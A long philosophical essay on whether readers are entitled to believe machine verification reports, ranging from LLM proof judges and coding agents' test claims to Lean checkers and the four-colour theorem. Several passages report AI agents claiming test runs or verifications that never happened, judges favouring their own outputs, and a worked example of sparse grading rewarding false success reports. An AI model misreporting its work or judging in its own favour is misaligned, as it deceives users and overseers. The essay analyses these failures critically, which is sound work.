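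Some failures are more serious than a missed step. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on university-level proofs, included a few problems that asked for a proof of something false. In one problem about networks, half of an if-and-only-if statement was wrong. Some models answered with a counterexample, and judges marked them down for it. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave one such answer 0.9 out of 1, on the grounds that the problem had probably been meant to elicit a proof. In an algebra problem, human graders gave zero to "proofs" of a false statement, while language-model judges rewarded them.

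Developers sometimes also report how consistent a judge is. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that eight runs of GPT-5 mini agreed with one another on 97.2% of the criteria they assessed. Another run is therefore unlikely to change the verdict, but the figure does not measure accuracy, since a judge that made the same mistakes on every run would score 100%. The paper separately compared the judge's verdicts with expert annotations on more than 3,400 items, which does bear on whether the verdicts are right.

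The record is better for narrower tasks, which suggests that a judge is more dependable when it has one well-defined thing to look for. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), one judge checked only final answers, and four others each looked for a particular kind of faulty step. The final-answer judge agreed with human graders almost perfectly, even though it ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Together, the five judges had an F1 score of 0.93. F1 is an average of precision and recall (the share of the relevant cases that a judge finds). *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro at spotting solutions that reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. A false-pass rate can't be calculated from F1 alone.

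The rates measured for mathematics do not apply to code or research. The earlier finding that even advanced models' verdicts on research and coding work contained substantial noise is a reason for caution, but it does not measure how often models pass faulty work. Testers could measure that for code by planting bugs. It is harder to measure for research because experts often disagree about whether a paper's conclusions are right, and nobody can count false passes without an agreed answer. People who rely on a model's approval of a research paper therefore mostly have no record to support doing so.

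### Judges that review their own work

A developer may use the same model to write a proof and to review it. The model may favour its own work, so its false-pass rate on other authors' proofs could be lower than the rate on its own.

Early measurements found that some language models favour their own texts when judging, but others don't. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how much a judge's scores rise when the text is its own, after adjusting for the text's quality. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own texts too high, two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own texts too low. Claude and GPT judges also tended to favour texts by other models from the same company.

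A model that prefers its own answer may be biased, or the answer may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addresses this by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. On one of its datasets, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even after allowing for the order of the answers and for how generous each judge was in general. The comparison is between judges, so it doesn't show which ranking was medically correct, but the models can't all be right if each ranks its own answer higher than the others do.

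In the same study, hiding who wrote the answer removed only about 8% of the bias, and taking away the scoring guide didn't weaken it. The judges apparently didn't need a label to favour their own answers, perhaps because they rate highly the kind of answer they tend to write.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model judging its own wrong answer to a hard question may prefer it to a correct one simply because it cannot identify the correct answer, for the same reason that it got the question wrong. The paper therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

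A blind spot harms the reader of a verification report as much as favouritism does, since both let faulty work through, but the two call for different precautions. Hiding the author's name might reduce favouritism, though it can't help a judge see an error that it would miss in anyone's work. A different reviewer could catch the error if it had different blind spots, which is less likely if it is closely related to the author. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) sets out a way to measure favouritism between related models without any judge scoring its own output, and it cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that functioned similarly to themselves. Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate faulty proofs for one of their datasets, so they did not test it as a judge.

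### Agents that report checks

To judge sample C, "I ran the test suite and all 412 tests pass", the reader needs to know how often agents write such a sentence without a passing run. The reader can't get that rate from Yang and colleagues' 37%, which covers unfaithful claims of every kind, or from the six contradicted reports in *AgentSWE*. Most of the configurations in *Low-Cost Assays* did well, so the rate probably varies a lot with the agent and the job.

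How much an invented test run matters depends on how informative a real one would have been. In *FeatureArc*, a real pass in the agent's own last run raised the expected pass rate on the hidden tests by only about two percentage points, to 52.7%. If one report in ten were invented, and the work behind those reports passed at the overall rate, the expected pass rate after a favourable report would fall only to about 52.5%, because even a real pass was weak evidence.

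Invented reports do more harm when the test suite is good. Suppose code that really passed was sound 95% of the time, and untested code was sound 50% of the time. If one in ten reported passes were invented, the reader's confidence would fall from 95% to 90.5%, and the chance of a fault would almost double, from 5% to 9.5%. Firms with the best tests therefore have the most to gain from attaching the printout to the report.

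### Whether people notice wrong verdicts

Experimenters can test whether readers monitor machine reports as Fricker requires. They can give readers a mixture of right and wrong verdicts and compare how often the readers accept each kind.

A reader's screening helps only if the reader accepts correct passes at a higher rate than wrong ones. Given 1,000 proofs, half of them valid, a judge with GPT-5.5's rates in the table would pass about 395 valid and 134 invalid proofs, so 75% of the passed proofs would be valid. A reader who accepts nine out of ten passes without regard to the proof does not change this figure. If the reader instead accepted nine out of ten of the correct passes but only half of the wrong ones, 84% of the proofs they accepted would be valid, which is better but still far from Fricker's "effective filter".

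Research on automated advice has found two opposite failures, as Karnatak and colleagues point out. In automation complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed in 2010, people follow faulty recommendations. In algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015, people see an automated adviser make minor errors and then reject its advice, even though it is better than the alternative. Making people more suspicious in general would lead them to accept fewer wrong verdicts but also to reject more right ones. Fricker requires people to distinguish good reports from bad ones, which neither group does.

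Both works are older than today's language models, so they show that people can fail in these ways but not how often readers of samples B and C do. More recent studies that Karnatak and colleagues cite found that displays of confidence, explanations, and descriptions of what a model can do all affect how much people rely on it. These cues help only if they vary with the model's accuracy. A judge that attached a fluent explanation to every verdict could make people rely more on its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones.

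Karnatak and colleagues argue that users' choices to accept or reject outputs are not enough to show that their reliance is warranted. A user might accept a correct output after examining the evidence for it, or only because the interface encouraged acceptance, and the experimenter would record the same choice. Fricker could partly accept this. Since she allows monitoring to be unconscious, a reader who reliably rejected wrong verdicts could satisfy her without being able to explain how they did it. But the experiment would have to include wrong verdicts that looked as confident as the right ones. Otherwise people might do well in the laboratory by following a cue that is useless elsewhere.

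Some reports give a reader more to monitor than others. If a judge rejects a proof and names a faulty step, the reader can go to that step and see whether the judge is right. A reader can test a verdict of "no errors found" only by reading the whole proof. Unfortunately, people act on the passes. One remedy would be for the judge to list the steps it found hardest to justify even when it passes a proof. This would provide part of what Karnatak and colleagues call epistemic access, a user's practical ability to inspect and contest the basis of an output, although the list might still omit a faulty step.

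### A figure that rests on machine ratings

People also read statistics based on language models' verdicts without seeing the verdicts themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure in September. The news report is good evidence that Anthropic published the estimate, but it adds little to the case that the estimate is right, because it repeats Anthropic's figure.

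To rely on the 26% figure, a reader would need to know what counts as leading. An engineer might choose a goal, leave Claude to plan and run the experiments, and reject its conclusion. People could reasonably disagree about who led that work. The reader would also need to know what the 26% is a share of. Claude might lead a quarter of all tasks but much less than a quarter of the working hours, if the tasks it led were mostly short.

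Then there are the raters' errors. The share of work that they label as Claude-led is a mixture of correct and mistaken labels:

labelled share = true share × (rate of correct labels on Claude-led work) + (1 − true share) × (rate of false labels on other work)

Suppose the raters give the label "Claude-led" to 90% of the work that Claude led. If they also give it to 5% of the other work, and 26% of all the work gets the label, then Claude led about 25% of the work. If they give it to 15% of the other work, the same 26% means that Claude led only about 15%. A reader could not tell from an overall agreement figure which case applied.

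The February estimate, which was below 1%, is some evidence that the raters rarely mislabelled other work as Claude-led. If they had mislabelled 15% of it, the estimate should have been about 15% or more. This evidence applies to August only if the same model rated both months' work by the same definition. Even then, errors that were rare in February could have become common by August, because the work may have become harder to classify. People and agents who collaborate closely leave more borderline cases than people who work mostly alone.

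When a company uses its model to rate that model's own contributions, the ratings may also reflect self-preference. The studies of self-preference measured how judges rate the quality of answers, not how they decide who led a project, so they don't show that the estimate is too high. They do give a reason to compare the ratings with someone else's. If the raters worked from Claude's own summaries of its work, any false claims in those summaries would carry over into the estimate, whereas logs and the engineers' accounts would provide a separate check.

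Outside scrutiny could supply some of these facts, but readers may not be able to see them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to describe the effect of the redactions, but the public has to take its word for how the hidden evidence supports those conclusions. The report also assessed how much AI sped up research, not how much of the research Claude led. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without speeding it up by a quarter if people had kept the most important work for themselves.

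Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measurements like this one. An evaluator with that access could draw a random sample of the work done in August, ask the people involved in each piece who had led it, and compare their answers with the models' ratings. If the sample were large enough, the comparison would give both error rates used in the formula.

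## Can anyone be entitled to believe a checker by default?

Few readers of a verification report have the evidence that reductionists require. The published false-pass rates cover certain models on certain tasks, and most people who read "No errors found" have never seen them. Anti-reductionists think such a reader may still properly believe the report, because warrant for believing others need not consist in reasons. Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge each argue for trusting speakers by default, but they appeal to different facts about speakers, only some of which may be true of a program.

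### Reid's two dispositions

Reid compares testimony with perception in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764). In both, the mind passes from a sign to a belief in what the sign signifies. A certain sensation in the hand makes us believe an object is hard, and we don't infer this from premises. Similarly, we hear a sentence and believe what it says.

Reid thinks people are born with two matching dispositions. The principle of veracity inclines speakers to say what they think, and the principle of credulity inclines hearers to believe them. Reid says even great liars tell the truth far more often than they lie. For credulity, his evidence comes from children. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, quotes him as arguing that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they do, but it is strongest in childhood and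 experience then limits it. A child who believed nothing until she had tested it could never learn from a teacher.

Credulity, the tendency to believe what we are told, would be a handicap if speakers did not tend to tell the truth. It persists when the words come from a machine, so a reader's default trust is sound only if something in the machine makes its reports tend to be true.

A proof checker's code links the word "accepts" to the result of the check more tightly than anything links a person's words to their thoughts, even though the checker has no thoughts and so can't be sincere. But readers have to learn about this link. Reid distinguishes original perceptions, which we can interpret without experience, from acquired ones, such as a jeweller's ability to see that a diamond is genuine. Someone who sees "exit code 0" and at once believes that a proof passed has an acquired perception,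 since a newcomer might reasonably guess that 0 meant failure.

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. People write that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they write that Lyon is, so the model learns to produce the true sentence. Its output thus reflects some of the writers' truthfulness. But this works best for facts that many people have written down, and nobody had written down whether this user's 412 tests passed this afternoon. From programmers' messages, a model can learn that "all tests pass" tends to follow a printout with no failures. It can also learn that the phrase tends to come at the end of a job, which could lead it to write the phrase there even when there is no printout.

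Later, developers reward outputs that people or automated graders rate highly. The effect on truthfulness depends on what the graders can see. Suppose a grader gives one point for a report that the tests passed, half a point for an admission that they failed, and nothing for a false report it catches. If it compares one report in ten with the log, a false report of success earns 0.9 points on average, so training will reinforce false reports. If it compares six in ten, a false report earns only 0.4 points on average, so training will reinforce admissions of failure instead.

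Training can therefore give a model something like veracity, but a reader can't take this for granted. Reid could assume that all the speakers he met shared one human constitution, but two versions of the same model may have been trained with quite different graders. A reader who investigates a model's graders is looking for the positive reasons that default entitlement was supposed to make unnecessary.

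### Coady's argument from language

Coady argues that if reports were generally false, children could not connect words with things, and there would be no common language in which to make reports. A child learns what "rain" means, for example, partly because people tend to say that it is raining when it is. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a review of Coady's book, calls this a transcendental argument, meaning one that starts from something we plainly have, here a public language, and works back to what must be true if we have it.

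Coady also uses the argument against Hume. If experience could confirm that reports usually match the facts, it should also be able to show that they usually don't. But if we found that a community's utterances were mostly false, we would have no clear reason to count them as reports.

Pigden's *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* offers two counterexamples. People raised from birth inside a shared computer simulation could teach one another a language, because a report of fruit on a nearby tree would match what the others then experienced, even though there was no tree. Pigden also imagines a community that habitually lies to outsiders about its religion, but whose lies visiting anthropologists still understand. Communication requires people to be generally honest about what everyone can observe, but they can be massively wrong or dishonest about theoretical matters.

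The validity of a long proof is a theoretical matter in this sense. So even if a human referee had written sample B, "No errors found, 9/10", Coady's argument would give us no assurance that it was true. Sample C, "I ran the test suite and all 412 tests pass", is a better candidate for that assurance because it is about something people can observe.

But people learned the words "test" and "pass" from other people, and a program can print these words without helping anyone learn them. If a script printed "No errors found" under every proof, its users would understand the message, no matter how many of the proofs were faulty.

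The argument does apply to a machine whose signals people have to learn by watching it. A proof-checking device might have a green lamp, a red lamp and no manual. If the lamps lit at random, nobody could discover that green meant "valid". Anyone who has worked out the meaning by watching the device therefore has good reason to think the green lamp tends to be right. But that reason comes from comparing the lamps with the proofs, which is the kind of evidence Hume wanted.

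### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, a person who understands what a source presents as true is entitled to accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge's defence doesn't depend on how children learn. Begby, in a review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding*, explains that the principle also doesn't assume that people say more true things than false ones. Hearers don't ordinarily use the principle as a premise. They believe what they hear without reasoning about it, and philosophers state the principle to explain why this can be proper.

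The explanation has three steps, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets them out:

1. Speech and writing indicate propositional thought, meaning thought whose content can be true or false.
2. Propositional thought indicates a rational source.
3. We can rely on rational sources to present truth.

Each step holds only if other things are equal. Majors (2015), in *What Entitlement Is*, stresses that the connections between content, source and truth provide the warrant, and that the hearer doesn't have to infer anything from them. Burge later withdrew a separate claim, that some knowledge from testimony doesn't depend on perception at all, but he kept the principle. As Graham remarks, the reasoning behind it would cover a Martian or an intelligent blob, so it doesn't exclude a program merely for being a program.

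The step from words to thought gives little support for believing Sample A, "accepts, exit code 0", since perhaps nobody had yet thought that this proof was valid. Samples B and C are more specific, but such detail is now weaker evidence that something understood the proof or remembered the test run. A fluent paragraph about a proof used to come nearly always from a person who knew some mathematics, but a language model can now write one whether or not its processing tracked the argument.

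*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "epistemia" for a condition in which a text's plausibility replaces evaluation of its truth, and denies that language models are epistemic agents. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, hold that language models increasingly function as such agents, because they can pursue epistemic goals autonomously and actively shape what people know. The two positions are partly compatible, because a system could pursue the goal of finding a proof's errors, in the sense Marchal and colleagues describe, without forming and revising beliefs as people do.

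Burge can accept that some fluent text has no thought behind it. He claims only that, in normal conditions, intelligible speech comes from rational sources, and he allows that even then an apparent assertion may be an illusion. His claim isn't about frequencies, so the spread of machine-written text doesn't refute it. But knowing that a model wrote sample B is directly relevant to whether its words indicate thought.

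Burge supports the step from thought to a rational source by arguing that thoughts presuppose a whole system of perceiving, reasoning and acting under norms of reason. A coding agent that runs commands, reads the results and changes its plan when something fails has more of such a system than a language-model judge that receives a proof and returns a score. The judge doesn't interact with the world in a comparable way, though this matters less for judging proofs, which are themselves text, than it would for judging restaurants.

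The last step, from a rational source to truth, requires the source to be both competent and sincere. Burge says that a rational person would not make assertions about matters on which they were not competent. The agents in *AgentSWE* that said they had verified code that never ran in its final form came close to making such assertions. People do this too. But if those agents are rational sources, they failed in the way this step assumes rational sources do not.

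Sincerity raises a different difficulty, because lying can be rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may have good practical reasons, but on his view lying still conflicts with that function. Batoon goes further in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, arguing that it is never rational to assert a lie.

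Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. Reason may have the function of giving a speaker true beliefs without having the function of passing them on to others. Assertion is an action, and practical reasons govern actions.

Graham also points out that something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may raise more false alarms than true ones, but it persists because it works often enough to keep rabbits alive. Much the same is true of trained models. Training strengthens habits that earn enough reward, so it would strengthen false reporting that earned 0.9 points on average. An agent might therefore have the function of reporting test results without doing so reliably. We have better grounds for thinking that a kernel performs its function, because people can read the rules it follows.

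Another of Graham's doubts uses Alvin Goldman's distinction between conditional and unconditional reliability. Memory is conditionally reliable because its outputs are mostly true if its inputs were. Much of what people tell us depends on what they have seen, so their rationality can't guarantee that their testimony is true unless their perception is also reliable. Similarly, an agent that always copied printouts correctly would be only conditionally reliable. Its reports would be as accurate as the printouts, but its correct copying would not be evidence that a report it wrote without a printout was accurate.

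### A competence for taking in speech

Burge's principle is also part of a more general account of entitlement, and Graham has developed a closely related one. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that for Burge a belief is warranted, unless something defeats it, when it comes from the normal exercise of a competence that is reliable in normal conditions. The competence need not be reliable everywhere, just as a healthy heart need not work outside a body.

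We use two competences when we learn from speech. One lets us understand what someone has presented as true, and the other takes us from understanding it to believing it. A reader of sample C can easily understand the claim that 412 tests pass, so any error would come in moving from understanding that claim to believing it.

For Graham, normal conditions are those that explain how a competence arose, through evolution and through each person's learning of a first language. Nearly every adult alive today learned to talk from other people, so conditions are not normal when the source is a machine, though the human competence for taking in speech may still be working normally.

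This does not by itself remove the entitlement. On Graham's reading of Burge, a hearer in abnormal conditions keeps the entitlement as long as the competence is working normally and nothing suggests that conditions have changed. If sample B arrives in an email and the recipient naturally takes it for a colleague's opinion, the recipient may be entitled to believe it. Someone who knows that a language model wrote it has a reason to suspect that conditions are abnormal, and so has a weaker claim to the default entitlement. Learning something true can weaken a person's warrant, as it does when the owner of a thermometer learns that it has been hanging in the sun.

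We keep our entitlement when we read a letter, even though nobody's competence evolved among printed books or telephones. A person wrote the letter, so the conditions that make human speech reliable still hold for the writer. Those conditions may not hold in sample B, so the argument can apply there without also ruling out letters.

A reader might also acquire a new competence. Someone who uses Lean every day for years, and sees it reject hundreds of their own faulty attempts, may come to believe automatically that the proofs it accepts are correct. If that habit is reliable in the conditions where it formed, it could give them an entitlement in Graham's sense, even if they couldn't explain what a kernel is. This is probably the best case for believing a checker by default, though it would apply only to people with the right experience.

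Users learn less from experience with a language-model judge. People improve their habits of belief by discovering mistakes, and a user who can't assess a proof will rarely discover that the judge was wrong to pass it. Such a user could spend years with a judge that passes half of all faulty proofs and grow more confident in it without getting better at telling when to trust it.

Fred Dretske's account of entitlement offers less help. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we have a right to beliefs we cannot resist, such as the belief that there is a bright screen ahead, provided a responsible person could not have avoided them either. Most people can withhold belief in sample C long enough to open the log, so the account does not give them a right to believe it by default.

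### Gullibility and defeaters

Elizabeth Fricker objects that a hearer who believes a speaker without assessing them believes blindly, which she calls gullibility. A default with no conditions would permit someone to believe every verdict from any program.

Anti-reductionists reply that defeaters filter out false testimony. An adult knows a great deal about the world and other people, so false statements often clash with something the adult already believes. Burge regards the default as a starting point that we often leave far behind. He even wonders, admitting to some exaggeration, whether it can ever settle the matter for anyone over eleven.

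This reply works to the extent that falsehoods come with defeaters. A colleague who never ran the tests may become vague when someone asks how long they took. Sample C reads the same whether or not the tests were run, and a model can give a plausible running time in either case. The report also won't conflict with a reader's other beliefs, because readers expect a result like 412 passing tests at the end of a job. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on sources outside the text to filter out false reports, such as a log, a second checker, or general knowledge about the kind of program that produced the report.

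Michael Williams argues against Dretske that anyone whose right to believe something can be defeated must be able to defend the belief when someone challenges it appropriately. Suppose Maya's client had written back that the software crashed on start-up and asked how she knew that the tests had passed. She could not have replied that she had no reason for doubt, because the client had just given her one.

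### Does general knowledge about models defeat every report?

By late 2026, most people who use language models at work have probably heard that the models sometimes misreport what they have done. If this knowledge defeats the default entitlement to believe for every report a model writes, the entitlement is useless for samples B and C, whether or not Reid or Burge is right.

The fact that a source is sometimes wrong can't by itself defeat the entitlement to believe it. Everyone knows that people sometimes lie, and if this defeated entitlement, nobody would be entitled to believe anyone. Graham holds that an occasional lie or mistake by a generally reliable speaker leaves the hearer's entitlement in place. How much a general fact about a source matters depends on how strongly it bears on the statement in question.

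Yang and colleagues found that 37% of agents' reports contained an unfaithful claim. If each report made ten claims, and each claim had the same independent chance of being unfaithful, a rate of about 4.5% per claim would produce that figure. A reader who knew this would have a good reason to doubt that everything in a report was right, but only a weak defeater for believing any one claim. Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If they are more common in claims about checks that left no record, the finding casts more doubt on those claims and less on the others.

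The general knowledge gives more reason to doubt language-model judges on difficult proofs. At the rates that Kong and colleagues measured, a reader who was undecided about a proof should still see about one chance in four that it is invalid, even after GPT-5.5 passes it. Someone who knows this has a defeater for any bare "No errors found" on a proof of that kind. The defeater doesn't extend to judges that only compare final answers, which have a much better record. It doesn't affect sample A either, even if a language model wrote the proof, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever the author is.

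Petruzella observes that people already adjust their trust in AI outputs according to the domain, the complexity of the task and the system's track record. He also argues that anyone who relies on these outputs in one domain but dismisses them in another needs a principled reason for the difference. Measured error rates can provide such a reason, unlike a general feeling that machines can't be honest.

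An anti-reductionist can therefore say that general knowledge defeats only some reports. For those reports, the two sides ask for much the same thing, because the reader needs something to defeat the defeater, such as the test printout, and that is a positive reason. But the reductionist wants the reader's reasons to support the whole belief, while the anti-reductionist wants them only to remove the doubt, after which the reader is again entitled to believe the report by default. On this view, if Maya's one doubt was whether the agent had run the suite, the printout would be enough, and she would not also need evidence that printouts are usually genuine.

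Some readers have never heard that models misreport. Many epistemologists hold that a person's entitlement to believe something can be defeated by doubts they ought to have, given the evidence around them, as well as by doubts they do have. A developer who approves agents' work for a living ought to know that agents sometimes report tests they never ran, while a client who has never used a coding agent may have a better excuse for not knowing.

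### Asking something of both sides

Jennifer Lackey thinks that reductionists put too much of the burden on the hearer and anti-reductionists too much on the speaker. In "It Takes Two to Tango" (2006), she argues that a hearer is justified in believing testimony only if both do their part:

- the speaker's statement is reliable, or otherwise a good guide to the truth;
- the hearer is a reliable or properly functioning recipient of testimony, in a suitable environment;
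- the hearer has no undefeated defeater;
- the hearer has positive reasons, though these need only be good enough to make it not irrational to accept the statement.

Lackey argues for the last condition with a story about Sam, who sees an alien drop a book in a forest. The book appears to be a diary in English, and Sam believes what he reads in it. The diary may be entirely accurate, and Sam has no evidence against it. But he has no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries, or whether their words mean what ours do. She concludes that it would be irrational for him to believe the diary, even though he has no defeater.

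Reid's point about children seems to count against requiring reasons. Lackey answers that a child who is too young to have reasons for trusting someone is also too young to recognise reasons for distrusting them. Anti-reductionists, who want hearers to be sensitive to defeaters, therefore face the same problem.

Lackey doesn't regard machines as testifiers, so her conditions apply to the three samples only by analogy. Someone who has never heard of Lean or proof checkers and receives "accepts, exit code 0" in a forwarded message is in roughly Sam's position. The kernel may be excellent, but this reader has no more reason to believe its output than Sam has to believe the diary. To have such a reason, it might be enough to know what the program is for and that outsiders have written other checkers to compare with it.

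With sample B, the problem may lie with the judge rather than the reader. Suppose a reader has seen a carefully presented false-pass rate of 2% for a judge whose true rate is 50%. The reader has done nothing wrong, but on Lackey's view they are not justified in believing the judge's verdict, because it isn't reliable.

For sample C, it helps that Lackey assesses the reliability of the statement rather than of the speaker's beliefs. In one of her examples, brain surgery has left a woman called Bertha consistently mistaking one animal for another and consistently lying about what she thinks she saw. The two faults cancel out, so what she says is almost always true and people can learn from her. An agent with no beliefs could likewise be a good source if its reports followed the printouts. A company could arrange this by having ordinary software copy the number of passes into the report, so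 the language model never generates it. Users would then need some reason to think their agent worked this way, and the company could give them one by documenting the design.

Lackey's view explains what went wrong in each of these cases, but it is of limited help to someone deciding whether to believe a report. They can judge whether the speaker meets Lackey's condition only from their own evidence. If that evidence is barely enough to keep belief from being irrational, they may be justified when the checker happens to be reliable and unjustified when it isn't, and the two situations will look the same to them.

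## Does a computer's check give the same kind of knowledge as following the proof?

Suppose one mathematician works through a proof line by line, and another, who has used Lean for years, sees it accept a formal version of the proof. Both may have warrant for believing the theorem, but the first seems to know it by thinking and the second by reading a screen. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether these are different kinds of knowledge. The question now matters in practice for mathematicians because some proofs are too long for anyone to follow.

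### Thinking and looking

A warrant is a priori if it gets its force from reason or understanding, and empirical if it gets any of its force from the senses. In Graham's examples, we know a priori that 5 + 7 = 12 and empirically that a car needs washing. The same belief can have both kinds of warrant, since a child can also learn that 5 + 7 = 12 by counting apples.

A priori warrant need not be certain. Burge holds that people can have it for false beliefs, and that experience can defeat it. For example, someone who finds a proof convincing might learn from a thermometer that she had a high fever when she read it. Her warrant came from reasoning, but the fever is a reason to doubt that reasoning.

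Whether a warrant is a priori or empirical also doesn't determine how strong it is. Suppose a reader follows a proof of 300 steps and has one chance in a thousand of going wrong at each. Her chance of making no mistakes is only about 74%. A good machine could do much better, so an empirical warrant for believing a theorem could be stronger than an a priori one.

The senses can also help a person reason without supplying any of the warrant. Many people need a diagram to follow a proof in geometry, but on the traditional view, the diagram only prompts their reasoning. If they later discovered that they had hallucinated the diagram, their reasoning would still be just as good.

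### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. They argued that a smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of neighbouring regions, called configurations. A computer then verified, one case at a time, that no such map could contain any of them.

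The computer ran for over a month, and nobody could survey all its steps. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that there is still no proof checkable by people without a computer.

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that our knowledge of the theorem therefore rests on an argument like this:

1. Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims.
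2. A carefully written program output the claim that all 1,834 configurations pass.
3. So all 1,834 configurations pass.

Tymoczko regarded the first premise as a claim about a machine's reliability, which only experience can support. He concluded that we do know the theorem, but only empirically. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote him as saying that computers had introduced experiments into mathematics, and that accepting the theorem commits us to changing what we mean by "proof".

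Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was not new, because mathematics had in some sense always been empirical. Even someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper depends on calculating reliably. Kai-Yee Wong objects to reasoning that this reply shares with Tymoczko's argument, and outlines an account on which people can gain a priori knowledge from computers and from testimony.

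### Memory, computers and thermometers

Burge's answer to Tymoczko, in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), begins with memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician wonders whether she has already proved a lemma, remembers doing so that morning, and carries on. She relies on her memory, but "my memory is reliable" isn't a premise of her proof. If it had to be one, no reasoning that takes time would be a priori, because all such reasoning uses memory.

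Burge calls memory a rational resource, meaning something we can draw on when we reason. He holds that we are entitled to believe what such resources provide unless we have a reason not to. On Duede and Davey's reading, eyesight is also a rational resource when a mathematician uses it to read her notes. A thermometer isn't one, because someone who relies on it is doing more than reasoning.

Burge counts Appel and Haken's computer as a rational resource because it carried out their reasoning faster and without fatigue. They understood the program well enough to say at any moment, at least in principle, which configuration it was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent, and they agree with Burge that Appel and Haken had a priori warrant for believing the output.

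News that the computer had a fault, for instance, could defeat this warrant. But Appel and Haken did not need evidence that the computer was free of faults. They did have to test the program while writing it. On this view, the tests established that the machine could do their reasoning for them, and the reasoning it did is their ground for believing the result.

Burge contrasts the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can understand. If the genius has nearly always been right, we have inductive grounds for believing the next claim, but we can't treat the genius's reasoning as an extension of our own.

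Mark McEvoy defends computer proofs against the charge that they are empirical. He rejects four arguments for that charge: that nobody can survey the proofs, that accepting them requires claims about the reliability of computers, that the machine or program may contain errors, and that computers bring an experimental element into mathematics. The argument from possible errors is particularly weak if a priori warrant can be fallible, since mathematicians make mistakes with pen and paper too.

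McEvoy's *Experimental mathematics, computers and the a priori* (2013) discusses a wider range of cases, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for all even numbers below 2 × 10¹⁸. For those numbers, the calculation is as conclusive as Appel and Haken's, but it gives only inductive support for larger numbers, because one of them might be an exception. So whether a computer's output proves a claim depends on the claim as well as the program.

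*Computers as a Source of A Posteriori Knowledge in Mathematics* (2016), a reply to McEvoy, accepts that the older literature needed his correction but argues that his defence fails. It also criticises the whole debate for oversimplifying its concepts. "Computer-assisted" is probably too broad a category for a single verdict, since a program that works through a list of cases has little in common with a network that guesses well.

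### Opaque networks and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey extend Burge's argument to these newer systems and borrow a distinction from Kathleen Creel. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know and understand the procedure it follows, and structurally transparent if they can see how its code carries out that procedure. Engineers understand how training adjusts a neural network, but they generally don't know what procedure the trained network follows.

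In one of Duede and Davey's examples, a mathematician trains a neural network to recognise which graphs (sets of points joined by lines) can be coloured with four colours. The network makes no mistakes on a set of new test graphs, then classifies every graph needed for the four-colour theorem as four-colourable. The mathematician may know which graph the network is processing, but not how it reaches its answer. Its test record gives her good inductive grounds for believing the answer, but she can't say that the network has done her reasoning for her.

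An opaque system can still lead people to a priori knowledge if they can check what it finds. In 2023, researchers used a language model to search for large sets of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three points in a line. The model wrote programs to generate such sets, and another program scored them. One of the sets had 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496. People could check the set for themselves, so they didn't have to trust the model.

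Duede and Davey argue that if the model instead produces a proof too long to read, a transparent proof checker can check it for us. At any moment, someone could in principle say what the checker is doing, such as confirming that inference 15,435 correctly applies a particular rule. If the checker finds no errors, we can know a priori that the theorem is true, even though an opaque system found the proof and nobody will ever read it.

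On this view, Sample A ("accepts, exit code 0") can give a reader a priori knowledge of a theorem, while Sample B ("No errors found, 9/10") can give only inductive grounds for believing it, however good the judge's record is. Sample C ("I ran the test suite and all 412 tests pass") is about an event on a particular computer, which nobody could know about a priori, even from a perfectly transparent program.

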